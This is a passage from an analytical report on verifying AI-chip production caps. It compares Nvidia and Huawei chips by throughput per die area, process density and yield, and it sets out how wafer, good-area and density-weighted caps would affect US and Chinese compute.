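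That omission matters for SMIC, because Ahmad and Wagner find that its N+3 process has a worse voltage-frequency curve than TSMC's N4 and N3P. N+3 transistors need a higher voltage to reach a given speed, so they waste more power. Two of the three kinds of processor core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 also failed to hold their rated maximum frequency, which suggests limits on heat, power or stability.

Nvidia raised transistor density again with the B200, although the B200 and H100 both use processes from the N5 family. The N4 version of N5 is only about 4% denser by the Bohr metric. The B200 has 208 billion transistors on about 1,600 mm², or 130 million per mm², which is a third more than the H100. If its dies are as large as 858 mm² each, the gain is still 23%. The B200's throughput per area is 12 to 29% higher than the H100's, so packing transistors more tightly on nearly the same process could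 explain most or all of that improvement.

### The same die at different speeds

Chip designers switch off some of a chip's cores, partly so that they can still sell a die with a defect in one of them. The H100's die has 144 cores, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), of which 132 are enabled in the fastest version and 114 in a version on a standard expansion card. Nvidia first rated the card at 800 TFLOPS, a fifth below the fastest version, while TechInsights put the gap at about a third. Both versions contain the same 814 mm² of silicon, so they would count equally toward a cap on die area.

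The spread is wider for Huawei's Ascend 950. Lockwood lists versions with 36, 32 and 28 active cores, rated at 547, 486 and 425 TFLOPS. All three deliver 15.2 TFLOPS per core, so they differ in speed only because they have different numbers of active cores. Huawei advertises a server with eight Ascend 950DTs at 3,400 TFLOPS, or 425 per chip, which matches the slowest version. At that speed, the 950 delivers 0.53 TFLOPS per mm², less than the 910C.

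### How Huawei redesigned the 910

US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. The 910B, redesigned so that SMIC could make it, appeared in Huawei's technical documents two years later. CSET compared it with the first generation using documents for the chips and for more than 20 servers that contain them. The fastest 910B reaches 400 TFLOPS, up from 320 in the first generation. Versions of the 910B have 20 to 25 active cores, down from 30 to 32.

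CSET attributes half of the 80 TFLOPS gain to a faster clock and a quarter to a second vector unit in each core. The last quarter comes from a change in counting, because Huawei rated the original 910 on its matrix units alone but the 910B on its matrix and vector units together. By the new method, the original would have been rated at 340 TFLOPS, so the real gain was 60 TFLOPS, or 18%.

Part of the increase in the 910B's clock speed only made up for the loss of more than a fifth of the cores. CSET calculates the chip's speed by multiplying 8,704 operations per core per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. With 25 cores, the chip needs a clock speed of about 1.84 GHz, 50% faster than the original's, to reach 400 TFLOPS.

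The die in the photograph described by Tom's Hardware is 46% larger than the original and appears to have 25 cores, which suggests that Huawei removed seven of the original 32 cores from the design. This fits neither of CSET's explanations for the missing cores. CSET suggested that Huawei might have kept a 32-core die and disabled the cores ruined by SMIC's low yields, or might have designed a smaller die to fit more on each wafer. Low yields could still explain the versions with only 20 cores.

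SMIC's N+2 and TSMC's N7 differ in density by only about 3% on the Bohr metric, so SMIC's less dense process is unlikely to be the main reason the die grew, although Tom's Hardware suspects it is. Huawei also enlarged the shared cache from 32 to 192 megabytes. The cache density measured in the Kirin 9030 implies about 21 mebibits per square millimetre on N+2, so the extra cache would take up about 60 of the additional 209 mm².

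Some of the remaining growth probably went to I/O. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on Huawei's 384-chip system, describes dies with their own network transceivers, which the original 910 had on a separate I/O die. The 910B's throughput per area, 0.60 TFLOPS per mm², is lower than the original's if only the original's compute die is counted (0.70), but higher if its I/O die is included (0.51).

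### The 910C against the H100

The 910C combines two dies with 24 active AI cores each. TSMC made most of these dies, according to Patel and colleagues, but this hardly affects the comparison because SMIC's N+2 and TSMC's N7 have very similar densities. The 910C has 79% of the H100's peak throughput on 1.6 times the area, so the H100 has 2.1 times the peak throughput per square millimetre.

N5's greater density than N+2 and N7 explains about 1.5 times of that lead, and 1.4 times remains.

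The part of the H100's lead that density does not explain grows slightly when both chips are counted the same way. Nvidia's 989 TFLOPS covers only matrix units, while Huawei's rating includes vector units, which contribute about 6% by CSET's formula. Excluding the vector units lowers the 910C to about 735 TFLOPS and raises the H100's lead per square millimetre to 2.2 times. Clock speed does not explain the gap, since the 910C runs at just under 1.9 GHz and the H100 at about 1.8 GHz. Disabled cores do not explain it either, since the H100 has 8% of its SMs switched off and the 910C has about 4% of its cores off. That leaves a design advantage of about 1.5 times, as large as the advantage from density.

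| Comparison, matrix units only | Throughput per area | From density | From clock speed | From matrix work per transistor per cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 910 ÷ A100 | 1.9 | about 1 | 0.87 | 2.1 |
| H100 ÷ A100 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.65 |
| H100 ÷ Ascend 910C | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 1.5 |

Cache explains a small part of the design gap. If each 910C die has 192 megabytes of cache, like the 910B, the cache fills about 150 mm², or 11% of the silicon. The H100's die has only 60 megabytes and is made on a denser process. No public source accounts for the rest of the area on Huawei's dies.

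The estimate of the H100's lead is fairly stable. Using 800 TFLOPS for the 910C reduces it to 2.0 times, and a 5% error in the area would change it by about 0.1. The split of that lead between density and design is less certain, because it assumes that both chips use their processes equally well. Lockwood gives the 910C about 53 billion transistors, which would be only 40 MTr/mm² across two dies. The H100 would then be 2.5 times as dense, enough to explain the whole lead. But the A100 fits slightly more transistors into 826 mm² on a comparable process, so Lockwood's figure may cover only one die or be wrong.

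Peak speeds may also overstate the 910C's performance. Peak ratings put it at 79% of the H100's, but DeepSeek's figure is 60%. Using DeepSeek's figure, the H100 does 2.7 times as much computing per square millimetre as the 910C.

### The newest chips and the choice of number format

The Ascend 950 is Huawei's current family of AI chips, and its successor is due in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). SMIC's N+3 process gives the Ascend 950 about 1.2 times the logic density of the 910C, and the fastest version has 1.17 times the 910C's throughput per area.

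The gain is even smaller for the matrix units alone. They run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the chip's total rating rises from 547 TFLOPS at 16 bits to 1,034 at 8 bits. If the vector units contribute the same amount to both totals, the difference of 487 TFLOPS is the matrix units' 16-bit throughput. That is 0.61 TFLOPS per mm², about 10% more than the 910C and less than the compute die of the original 910 from 2019. Huawei used some of the new die for other features, including support for 4-bit and 8-bit floating-point formats and, as Epoch AI notes, hardware that makes the chip easier to program.

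Nvidia's throughput per area rose by a factor of 6.6 over the three product generations from the A100 to Rubin. Epoch AI gives a transistor density of 224 MTr/mm² for Rubin's N3P process, about 2.5 times that of N7, so density again explains less than half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Rubin's figure is also higher because Nvidia moved much of the I/O to separate dies, which the table leaves out.

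Rubin's lead over the H100 depends heavily on the number format. Rubin's throughput per square millimetre is 2.1 times the H100's at 16 bits and 4.5 times at 8 bits, where Nvidia rates Rubin at 17,500 TFLOPS. According to valley.town, Nvidia widened the matrix units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but not for 16-bit numbers.

The same choice would change a conversion factor between Chinese and Taiwanese silicon. N3P is twice as dense as SMIC's N+3, but Rubin has 3.7 times the throughput per square millimetre of the fastest Ascend 950 at 16 bits and 8.5 times at 8 bits.

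## From wafer starts to working dies

A wafer of large AI dies loses about a quarter of its area before counting defects, because rectangular dies don't fill a round wafer. Defects then ruin between a third and four fifths of the dies, depending mainly on how mature the process is. Two countries that start the same number of wafers can therefore differ by a factor of four in how much working silicon they produce.

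### Losses before the first test

Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, a model of what chips cost to make, split the yield of a chip with one die into four factors:

overall yield = wafer yield × die yield × packaging yield × test yield

Wafer yield is the share of wafers that make it through the factory. Some break, and the fab scraps others when a machine fault spoils a layer. Fabs also run monitor wafers, which carry no product, to check machine settings, and use whole wafers for trial runs of new designs. Foundries rarely publish these numbers. A treaty that counted wafer starts would have to specify whether to include monitor and trial wafers, since a fab could otherwise label production wafers as tests.

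Further losses come from geometry. Fabs leave a narrow ring at the rim of the wafer unused, and dies that would overlap the ring are incomplete. The saw also needs lanes between the dies, which it destroys as it cuts. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ g

Here d is the diameter of the usable part of the wafer, S is the area of one die plus its share of the lanes, and g is the diagonal of that enlarged rectangle. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

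CSET calculated this number for the compute die of the original Ascend 910, which measures 31.25 × 14.6 mm. With a 3 mm unused ring and 0.1 mm lanes, d is 294 mm, S is 31.35 × 14.7 = 460.8 mm², and g is 34.6 mm. The formula gives 147.3 − 26.7 = 120.6, or 120 whole dies, the same as CSET's figure. Laying the dies in rows centred on the wafer also gives 120. The 120 dies cover 77% of the wafer, incomplete dies 18%, the unused ring 4% and the lanes less than 1%.

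The formula is less reliable for the largest dies. For a die of 25 × 32 mm, about the size of Nvidia's H100, it gives 61 dies per wafer, but a centred grid holds 67. An inspector would get a more accurate figure by counting the dies on a patterned wafer.

### Three models of die yield

Test equipment then probes every die on the finished wafer. The share that works depends on defect density, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. Multiplying this density, D, by the die's area in square centimetres, A, gives the average number of fatal defects per die:

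λ = D × A

Engineers use several formulas to get from λ to the yield Y, the share of dies with no fatal defect:

- Poisson: Y = e^(−λ)
- Murphy: Y = ((1 − e^(−λ)) ÷ λ)²
- Negative binomial: Y = (1 + λ ÷ α)^(−α)

The constant e is about 2.718, and α is the cluster parameter, which describes how unevenly the defects are spread.

The Poisson formula assumes that defects land independently of each other. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, by Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, explains that the formula greatly underestimates the yield of large dies because real defects cluster. When ten defects fall on the same die, they ruin only that die instead of as many as ten. In 1964 Murphy accounted for clustering by letting the defect density vary between zero and twice its average, with values near the average the most likely.

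In the negative binomial formula, the user sets the amount of clustering with the parameter α, and a small α means strong clustering. Bogdanov and colleagues give typical values from 0.3 to 7. When α is above 4 or 5, the result is close to that of the Poisson formula.

### The same wafer at two defect densities

A reasonable defect density for a mature process is 0.05 defects per cm². Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* takes this figure from TSMC's chart for the N5 family. For an immature process, Epoch AI offers a hypothetical case in which a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip has a yield of 70%, which implies 0.26 defects per cm² under the Poisson formula.

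The table applies both densities to a wafer that holds either 67 dies of 800 mm² or 298 dies of 200 mm². The last two columns give averages per wafer, calculated with Murphy's formula.

| Die area (mm²) | Defects per cm² | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial (α = 2) | Working dies | Good die area (mm²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 0.05 | 67% | 68% | 69% | 45.5 | 36,400 |
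| 800 | 0.26 | 12% | 18% | 24% | 11.9 | 9,500 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 90% | 91% | 91% | 270 | 54,000 |
| 200 | 0.26 | 59% | 61% | 63% | 181 | 36,200 |

The mature process produces 3.8 times as much good area from the same wafer when the dies are large, but only 1.5 times as much when they are small. An immature process making small dies produces about as much good area per wafer as a mature process making large ones.

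That comparison overstates the advantage of small dies, because four of them need extra circuits to work together as one processor. Feng and Ma assume that these circuits take up 10% of each die. Even so, the gain is large, and Epoch AI thinks it is probably why Huawei went from dies of about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C to about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950. At 0.26 defects per cm², that change would raise the yield from 23% to 39%.

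The choice of formula has little effect on the estimated yield for the mature process but a large effect for the immature one. At 0.26 defects per cm², the large die's yield is 16% with α = 7 and 54% with α = 0.3.

TSMC's N5 shows how far a process can improve. While N5 was still in trial production, AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* used a defect density of 1.271 per cm², which gave a 100 mm² die a yield of 32%. In 2020, DV Hardware's *TSMC* reported a density of 0.10 to 0.11 per cm². By Murphy's formula, the yield of an 800 mm² die would have been about 1% at 1.271 defects per cm² and 46% at 0.10 to 0.11, compared with 68% at 0.05.

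Large dies also need a lower defect density than most chips. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, says that anything below 0.5 defects per cm² is usually good. At 0.5, a 100 mm² phone chip would have a yield of about 62%, but an 800 mm² AI die would have a yield of only 6%.

### Dies with some cores switched off

All three formulas count a die as lost if it has a single fatal defect, but Nvidia and Huawei also sell dies whose faulty cores they have switched off.

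The original Ascend 910, which has 32 AI cores on 40% of its compute die, shows how much selling dies with faulty cores can raise yield. At an assumed 0.26 defects per cm², the Poisson formula gives 31% of dies with no defects. In 49% of dies, the area outside the cores would have no defects, and almost all of those dies would have at most two faulty cores. If Huawei sold all of those dies with at least 30 working cores, the fewest in any version of the chip, its yield from the same wafers would be 49% instead of 31%.

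Allowing more faulty cores would add almost no working dies in this example, because a defect outside the cores still makes the die unusable. Designers can also reduce that risk, for instance by adding spare rows to the cache, and wafer-scale processors use spare parts across an entire wafer.

A die counts as "good" if it meets a standard set by the company selling it. CSET believes Huawei lowered the number of active cores in one version of the Ascend 910B from 25 to 24. A change like that turns some failed dies into good ones without any improvement at the factory.

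The same ambiguity affects reported yields. Tom's Hardware reports that four out of five dies that SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, miss their targets, which include clock speed, voltage and freedom from defects. Some of the rejected dies could still go into lesser products, so the 20% yield for Cambricon's main product may understate the share of usable dies.

### Losses in packaging

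Packaging losses grow with the number of parts in a package. In Feng and Ma's model, each of the n dies in a package bonds successfully to the interposer with probability y₂, and the interposer then bonds to the base of the package with probability y₃. The share of packages that survive both steps is y₂ⁿ × y₃. A package like Nvidia's Blackwell has ten parts to bond (two logic dies and eight memory stacks). If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 90% of packages survive.

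Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% for Huawei's Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025. At that rate, Huawei would need five sets of good dies for every four finished chips. A treaty that counted good dies after wafer testing would include the fifth set, even though it would be lost in packaging and never do any computing.

### Published yields for SMIC and TSMC

Foundries seldom disclose yields for particular customers' chips, so most figures for SMIC come from newspapers and investment banks. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) and Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* both relay Financial Times reporting. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* relays part of a Morgan Stanley report that appeared on social media. Kim's *CXMT to Be Self-Sufficient for Half of DRAM Needs by 2028* (2026) gives a Goldman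 Sachs forecast. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Breakthrough 7nm Chips Projected at 50% Yield* gives an older estimate from a Nomura analyst.

| Period | What the figure covers | Yield | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before Huawei's return to 7 nm phone chips | SMIC's 7 nm process | About 50% | Nomura |
| Early 2024 | Huawei's AI chips | 20% | Financial Times |
| February 2025 | Ascend 910C, on SMIC N+2 | Nearly 40% | Financial Times |
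| End of 2025 (forecast) | AI chips made by SMIC | 30% | Morgan Stanley |
| 2026 (estimate) | SMIC's advanced processes | 23% | Goldman Sachs |
| Not stated | TSMC's 7 nm process | Above 90% for some designs | Kim |
| 2025 or later (calculated) | Nvidia's RTX 5090 die, on TSMC 4NP | 69% without any defect | Tom's Hardware |

Yield estimates for AI dies at SMIC range from 20 to 40%, and they don't rise steadily over time. Goldman Sachs's figure for 2026 is just over half what the Financial Times reported for early 2025. Goldman's figure should be higher, since it covers all of SMIC's advanced production, including phone chips, which are smaller than AI dies and so tend to have higher yields. SMIC's move to the newer N+3 process might explain some of the drop, but the two sources may disagree.

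It's also unclear what the Financial Times figures measure. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* doubts that the Ascend 910B's yield was as low as 20%, because production at that yield would have made no financial sense, and suggests the reporter may have misunderstood the number. If the 40% for the Ascend 910C refers to finished chips, and packaging succeeded 80% of the time, then the yield of the sets of dies before packaging was 50%. TSMC also made most of the dies used in the 910C, so the yield of finished chips may be weak evidence of SMIC's yield.

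The 90% yield for TSMC is a poor benchmark for AI chips because, at the 0.05 defects per cm² of its mature N5 process, only dies smaller than about 210 mm² reach it. A fairer comparison uses the same die at both foundries. By Murphy's formula, a yield of 20 to 40% on a 665 mm² Ascend die implies 0.15 to 0.29 defects per cm² at SMIC, three to six times TSMC's density. At TSMC's density, the same die would yield 72%, so SMIC's yield would be between a quarter and just over half of TSMC's.

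Other analysts also describe SMIC's yields as low but give no figures. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, attribute its poor 7 nm yields to an immature process, export controls and the size of the Ascend dies. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that low yields will keep N+3 from being viable for data-centre chips. Huawei nevertheless put the Ascend 950 into mass production on N+3, with smaller dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* identifies smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to reach reasonable yields.

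### What each count rewards

Under a cap on wafer starts, defective dies use up part of a state's allowance, but a producer with an immature process also has much more room to increase its output of working dies. Goldman Sachs expects SMIC's yield to reach 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035. With constant wafer starts and die sizes, SMIC's output of working dies would more than double by 2030 and more than triple by 2035. A producer that already has a yield of 68% can increase its output by at most about 50% by reducing defects. Both could also get more usable dies from each wafer by making the dies smaller or by selling dies with more cores switched off.

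These gains are good for the producer, but they mean that a fixed wafer cap permits more compute each year. A low cap might slow the gains because, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, TSMC says that high production volumes and a wide variety of products reduce defects fastest.

Negotiators could instead count gross die area, the total area of all whole dies on the wafers, whether or not they work. An inspector could measure it on a patterned wafer. But it corrects only for the area lost at the rim and in the lanes, which was 16 to 24% in the examples above, and not for the much larger differences in yield.

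Counting good die area removes those differences. A state with many defects could start more wafers until it had made as much working area as its rival. It would still have a reason to improve its yield, because wafers are expensive, but a higher yield would no longer raise its limit.

But the producer supplies the test results, and it would gain by understating its yield. If 70% of a fab's dies work and it reports 60%, it hides one good die in seven. It could do this by setting a strict test standard, storing the dies that narrowly fail, and selling them later.

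Inspectors could check whether the yields a fab reports for dies of different sizes are consistent. If a fab yields 95% on a 100 mm² phone chip, its yield on an 800 mm² die from the same process should be between about 66 and 76%, depending on how much the defects cluster. This check is much weaker for an immature process. A 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone chip is compatible with anything from 12 to 45% on an 800 mm² die.

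A treaty could avoid relying on test data by counting every whole die as good unless the producer destroyed it in front of an inspector. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already treats broken chips this way. Producers would then have to either count each partly defective die against their quota or destroy it. They would probably destroy the worst ones, since a die with a third of its cores switched off would count for as much area as a perfect one.

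Timing is a reason to prefer the wafer count. In its model of Huawei's output, Epoch AI allows five months from wafer start to finished chip for memory wafers. If logic wafers take about as long, a factory with steady production has roughly 40% of a year's output in progress at any time, and the treaty would have to specify whether wafers started before it took effect count toward the first year's limit.

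A fab under a wafer cap can stop on the day it reaches its quota, but under a cap on good area it has to guess its yield months in advance. If it plans for a 30% yield and gets 40%, it exceeds its limit by a third without starting any extra wafers.

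## Which state an equal silicon cap favours

If the United States and China each made the same area of silicon for AI chips, the American chips would do two to nine times as much computing, depending on the chip generation and number format. The present lead is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. An equal silicon cap therefore favours the United States compared with an equal compute cap, but favours China compared with no cap.

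### A million square millimetres each

Suppose each country may make one million mm² of good logic die. The United States uses its allowance for Nvidia's H100, and China uses its allowance for Huawei's Ascend 910C. Nvidia's chips count as American in this example, although TSMC makes them in Taiwan. A real treaty would have to specify whether silicon counts against the country of the designer, the factory or the buyer.

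An H100 has one logic die of 814 mm², so the American allowance covers 1,228 chips. At 989 TFLOPS each in 16-bit arithmetic, they reach 1.21 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is a million TFLOPS). A 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, so the Chinese allowance covers 751 chips. At 781 TFLOPS each, they reach 0.59 exaFLOPS. The United States gets 2.1 times as much compute from the same area.

This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the cap. The cap used here is far too small to be realistic, since Nvidia's chips for 2026 will contain about 9.4 billion mm² of logic die if all 5.9 million of them have two dies of about 800 mm².

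The calculation also assumes that every good die ends up in a working chip. If packaging yield were 80%, as Epoch AI assumes for Ascend chips, China would finish about 600 of its 751 chips and get 0.47 exaFLOPS.

### The same number of wafers

A cap on wafer starts widens the gap, because SMIC loses a larger share of its dies to defects than TSMC does. The yields below are illustrative assumptions, since neither foundry publishes its own for these chips. The H100 yield is 68%, which Murphy's formula predicts for a mature process. For the 910C, the yield is 30%, the middle of the published range for AI dies made at SMIC.

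A wafer holds about 60 dies of the H100's size or 76 of the 910C's, by the usual formula and assuming roughly square dies. The United States would get 40,800 good dies from 1,000 wafers, enough for 40,800 H100s with 40 exaFLOPS in total. China would get 22,800 good dies from the same number of wafers, but each 910C needs two, so it could make 11,400 chips with 8.9 exaFLOPS in total. The American lead grows from 2.1 times to 4.5 times.

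The lead depends heavily on the Chinese yield. It would be 3.4 times at a 40% yield and 6.8 times at 20%, which is the yield that Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* implies for another Chinese designer's dies. Nvidia's yield would probably be higher than 68%, since it can sell an H100 die with up to 12 of its 144 cores switched off.

Under an area cap, yield affects a state's costs but not its compute. To reach a cap of one million square millimetres of good die, the United States would need to start about 30 wafers and China about 66.

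### Chips of 2026

The gap in performance per square millimetre is wider between Nvidia's Rubin and Huawei's Ascend 950 than between the H100 and the 910C. With a million square millimetres each, the United States would get 2.5 exaFLOPS from Rubin at 16-bit precision and China would get 0.68 from the fastest Ascend 950, a 3.7-fold American lead. At 8-bit precision the lead would be 8.5-fold.

Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950's 4-bit speed at 2,000 TFLOPS. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists Rubin's 4-bit training speed as 35,000 TFLOPS, which puts the lead at 8.8 times. It also lists 50,000 TFLOPS for running trained models, but that figure relies on a shortcut for matrices with many zeros. HWCooling puts Rubin's speed without the shortcut at 25,000 TFLOPS, which would cut the lead to 6.3 times.

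Many of the chips Nvidia sells in 2026 are B300s, an improved version of the B200, rather than Rubins. Epoch AI compares the B300's 13,500 TFLOPS at 4 bits with the Ascend 950's 2,000, which makes the B300 6.75 times as fast per chip. But the B300 has about twice as much logic silicon, so it is only about 3.4 times as fast per square millimetre.

Huawei's smaller dies help it under a wafer cap. A yield of 30% on the 910C's die implies about 0.20 defects per cm², and at that density a 400 mm² die like the Ascend 950's would yield 47%. If Rubin's dies yield 68%, the American lead from equal wafer starts is 4.8 times at 16 bits, not much more than the 3.7 times from equal area. But SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3, which is newer than the 910C's N+2 process and may well have a higher defect density. If the Ascend 950's yield were also only 30%, the lead would be 7.5 times.

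| Equal cap | Chips compared | Number format | US (exaFLOPS) | China (exaFLOPS) | US lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million mm² of good die | H100 and 910C | 16-bit | 1.21 | 0.59 | 2.1 |
| 1 million mm² of good die | Rubin and Ascend 950 | 16-bit | 2.5 | 0.68 | 3.7 |
| 1 million mm² of good die | Rubin and Ascend 950 | 8-bit | 10.9 | 1.3 | 8.5 |
| 1 million mm² of good die | Rubin and Ascend 950 | 4-bit | 21.9 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
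| 1,000 wafer starts (illustrative yields) | H100 and 910C | 16-bit | 40 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 wafer starts (illustrative yields) | Rubin and Ascend 950 | 16-bit | 83 | 17 | 4.8 |

An equal area cap has not always favoured American designs. In 2020 the best chips were Nvidia's A100 and Huawei's original Ascend 910, and TSMC made both on very similar processes. If the cap had counted only compute dies, a million square millimetres would have given Huawei 0.70 exaFLOPS and Nvidia 0.38.

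### Weighting area by density

Node-weighted area is the obvious remedy, since a lower weight for SMIC's process would let China make more silicon.

If the weights follow transistor density and TSMC's N5 family has a weight of 1, SMIC's N+2 has a weight of 0.68, because it has about 93 million transistors per mm² and N5 has 137.6 million. China's allowance then rises from 1 million to 1.48 million mm², its compute rises to 0.87 exaFLOPS, and the American lead falls from 2.1 times to 1.4 times.

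For the chips of 2026, the reference process is TSMC's N3P, which is used for Rubin and has a density of about 224 million transistors per mm². SMIC's N+3 has a density of 113.4 million, so its weight is 0.51. This weight nearly doubles China's allowance and cuts the American lead at 16 bits from 3.7 times to 1.9 times. On a logarithmic scale, density weights close about half of the gap for both pairs of chips. At 8 bits, however, the American lead is still 4.3 times after weighting, because most of Rubin's advantage in that format comes from its design.

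Negotiators would also have to decide how much of a die to treat as memory, which hardly shrank in TSMC's recent processes. If they assumed that a die is half logic and half memory by area, N+3's weight would be about 0.66. China's allowance would then be 1.5 million mm² instead of 2.0 million, and the American lead would be a factor of 2.4.

### Weighting area by throughput

Weights based on measured throughput would close the gap completely, but only by counting operations instead of silicon. The 910C does 0.48 times as many 16-bit operations per square millimetre as the H100. With that weight, China could make 2.07 million mm² and would get the same 1.21 exaFLOPS as the United States. The trouble is clear from the arithmetic:

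counted area = die area × (chip's throughput ÷ die area) ÷ H100's throughput per area

The die area cancels out, leaving the chip's speed divided by a constant, which is a number of H100-equivalents. An inspector would then have to establish the clock speed, the number of active cores and the number format, which counting silicon was meant to make unnecessary.

A compromise is to set one throughput weight for each process, based on a typical chip. Area would still matter, and designers could still gain by doing better than the typical chip. But the weight would depend on which chip the negotiators chose. The A100, the 910C and the compute die of the original Ascend 910 are made on processes of almost the same density, but they have 0.31, 0.48 and 0.58 times the H100's throughput per area, respectively. A country making 7 nm silicon could therefore get an allowance anywhere from 1.7 million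 to 3.2 million mm².

| Chips compared | Basis of the weight | Weight on SMIC's process | China's allowance (million mm²) | US lead at 16 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 and 910C | None | 1 | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| H100 and 910C | Density | 0.68 | 1.48 | 1.4 |
| H100 and 910C | Throughput | 0.48 | 2.07 | 1 |
| Rubin and Ascend 950 | None | 1 | 1.00 | 3.7 |
| Rubin and Ascend 950 | Density, logic only | 0.51 | 1.98 | 1.9 |
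| Rubin and Ascend 950 | Density, half memory | 0.66 | 1.52 | 2.4 |
| Rubin and Ascend 950 | Throughput at 16 bits | 0.27 | 3.66 | 1 |

Even the throughput weight in the last row equalises compute in only one format. At 8 bits, the United States would still lead by 2.3 times.

Published speeds are an unreliable basis for a weight. On paper, the 910C performs 79% as well as an H100, but DeepSeek estimates 60%. Using that estimate would raise China's allowance from 2.07 million to about 2.7 million mm². Some specifications also contain mistakes. CSET found that the clock speed listed in Huawei's documents for one version of the Ascend 910B, 1.65 GHz, didn't fit the chip's rated performance, and concluded that the true speed was 1.8 GHz. A weight calculated from the listed speed would have been 8% too low.

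### How errors in a weight affect the cap

A country's compute under a weighted cap is:

compute = cap × throughput per area ÷ weight

Any error in the weight changes how much compute the country gets. If a weight is 10% too low, the country gets 11% more compute than the negotiators intended, and if it is half what it should be, the country gets twice as much. The error applies to every wafer made on the process until somebody corrects the weight, so it doesn't average out over many chips as errors in measuring individual dies might.

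Nvidia produces so much compute that a small percentage error in a cap would allow a large amount extra. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output in 2026 to equal 23 million H100s and Huawei's to equal 880,000. If a cap were meant to limit the United States to 23 million H100-equivalents, a weight 10% too low would allow an extra 2.6 million, about three times Huawei's whole output.

Errors of 10% or more are likely given current public evidence. If N+2 turned out to use double diffusion breaks, its density would be 78 MTr/mm² instead of 93, and China's allowance in the H100 example would rise from 1.48 million to 1.76 million mm².

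Companies usually advertise high densities, but under a weighted cap they would want to report low ones. If negotiators based N+3's weight on Huawei's own figure of 155 MTr/mm² instead of the 113.4 that Ahmad and Wagner calculate, China would lose 27% of its allowance.

Chips with stacked logic dies make this worse. Huawei's method for calculating density counts the transistors in every layer but divides by only the package footprint. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that this method would give AMD's MI450X, an American AI chip with one logic die on top of another, a density of 460 MTr/mm². A treaty that weighted area by such a density and also counted the area of both layers would count the second layer twice.

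Even a weight that is exactly right for a process can misjudge a particular chip made with it. Nvidia's H100 and B200 would have almost the same weight, although the B200 has about a third more transistors per square millimetre.

### Is equal area fair?

The case against an equal cap on silicon area is strongest for a country in China's position, because its main way to compensate for less dense silicon is to make more of it. TechInsights asks whether SMIC could offset the effect of export controls by doubling its wafer capacity while Huawei uses advanced packaging. Huawei aims to make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects the 970's process to be only about 20% denser, so most of the gain would have to come from more silicon area, through larger dies or more dies in each package.

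If the Ascend 970's compute gain over the Ascend 950 came only from higher density and more silicon, each 970 would have about 3.3 times the logic area of a 950. Under a fixed area cap, China could then make 30% as many 970s as 950s, and its total compute would rise by 20%.

The United States would meanwhile gain from every new TSMC process. Nvidia's next generation after Rubin, called Feynman, should arrive in 2028 on a process in the 1.6 nm class. But SMIC is also improving, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's leading process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. If so, density would keep the gap between them about the same. At 16 bits, Nvidia's lead grew from 2.1 times with the H100 to 3.7 times with Rubin, more because newer products reached a denser process than because TSMC began improving faster. The lead grew more at 8 bits, mostly because of design.

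An American negotiator could reply that a cap restricts only a country that can reach it. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production at 1.07 million Ascend 950-family chips and 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, which adds up to about 1.4 billion mm² of logic die. That is 15% of Nvidia's area but provides less than 4% of Nvidia's compute. An equal cap of 3 billion mm² a year would force Nvidia to cut production by two thirds, while Huawei could double its own. Nvidia would still make about eight times as much compute as Huawei does now.

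Huawei could not use the extra allowance right away, because HBM supply limits its output. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese-made HBM. It expects memory to become less of a constraint by 2028, and notes that putting more compute on each chip could make SMIC's wafer output the limit instead. A silicon cap could therefore start to restrict China a few years after it signed, even if the cap had little effect at first.

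It is harder to judge whether China could reach a wafer cap, because estimates of its capacity conflict. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that the whole country produces fewer than 20,000 a month and aims to reach 100,000 within one or two years. At the yields assumed above, Nvidia's chips for 2026 need about 24,000 wafers a month. By the higher estimate, SMIC already has enough capacity to reach an equal cap set at that level, though phone chips use some of that capacity.

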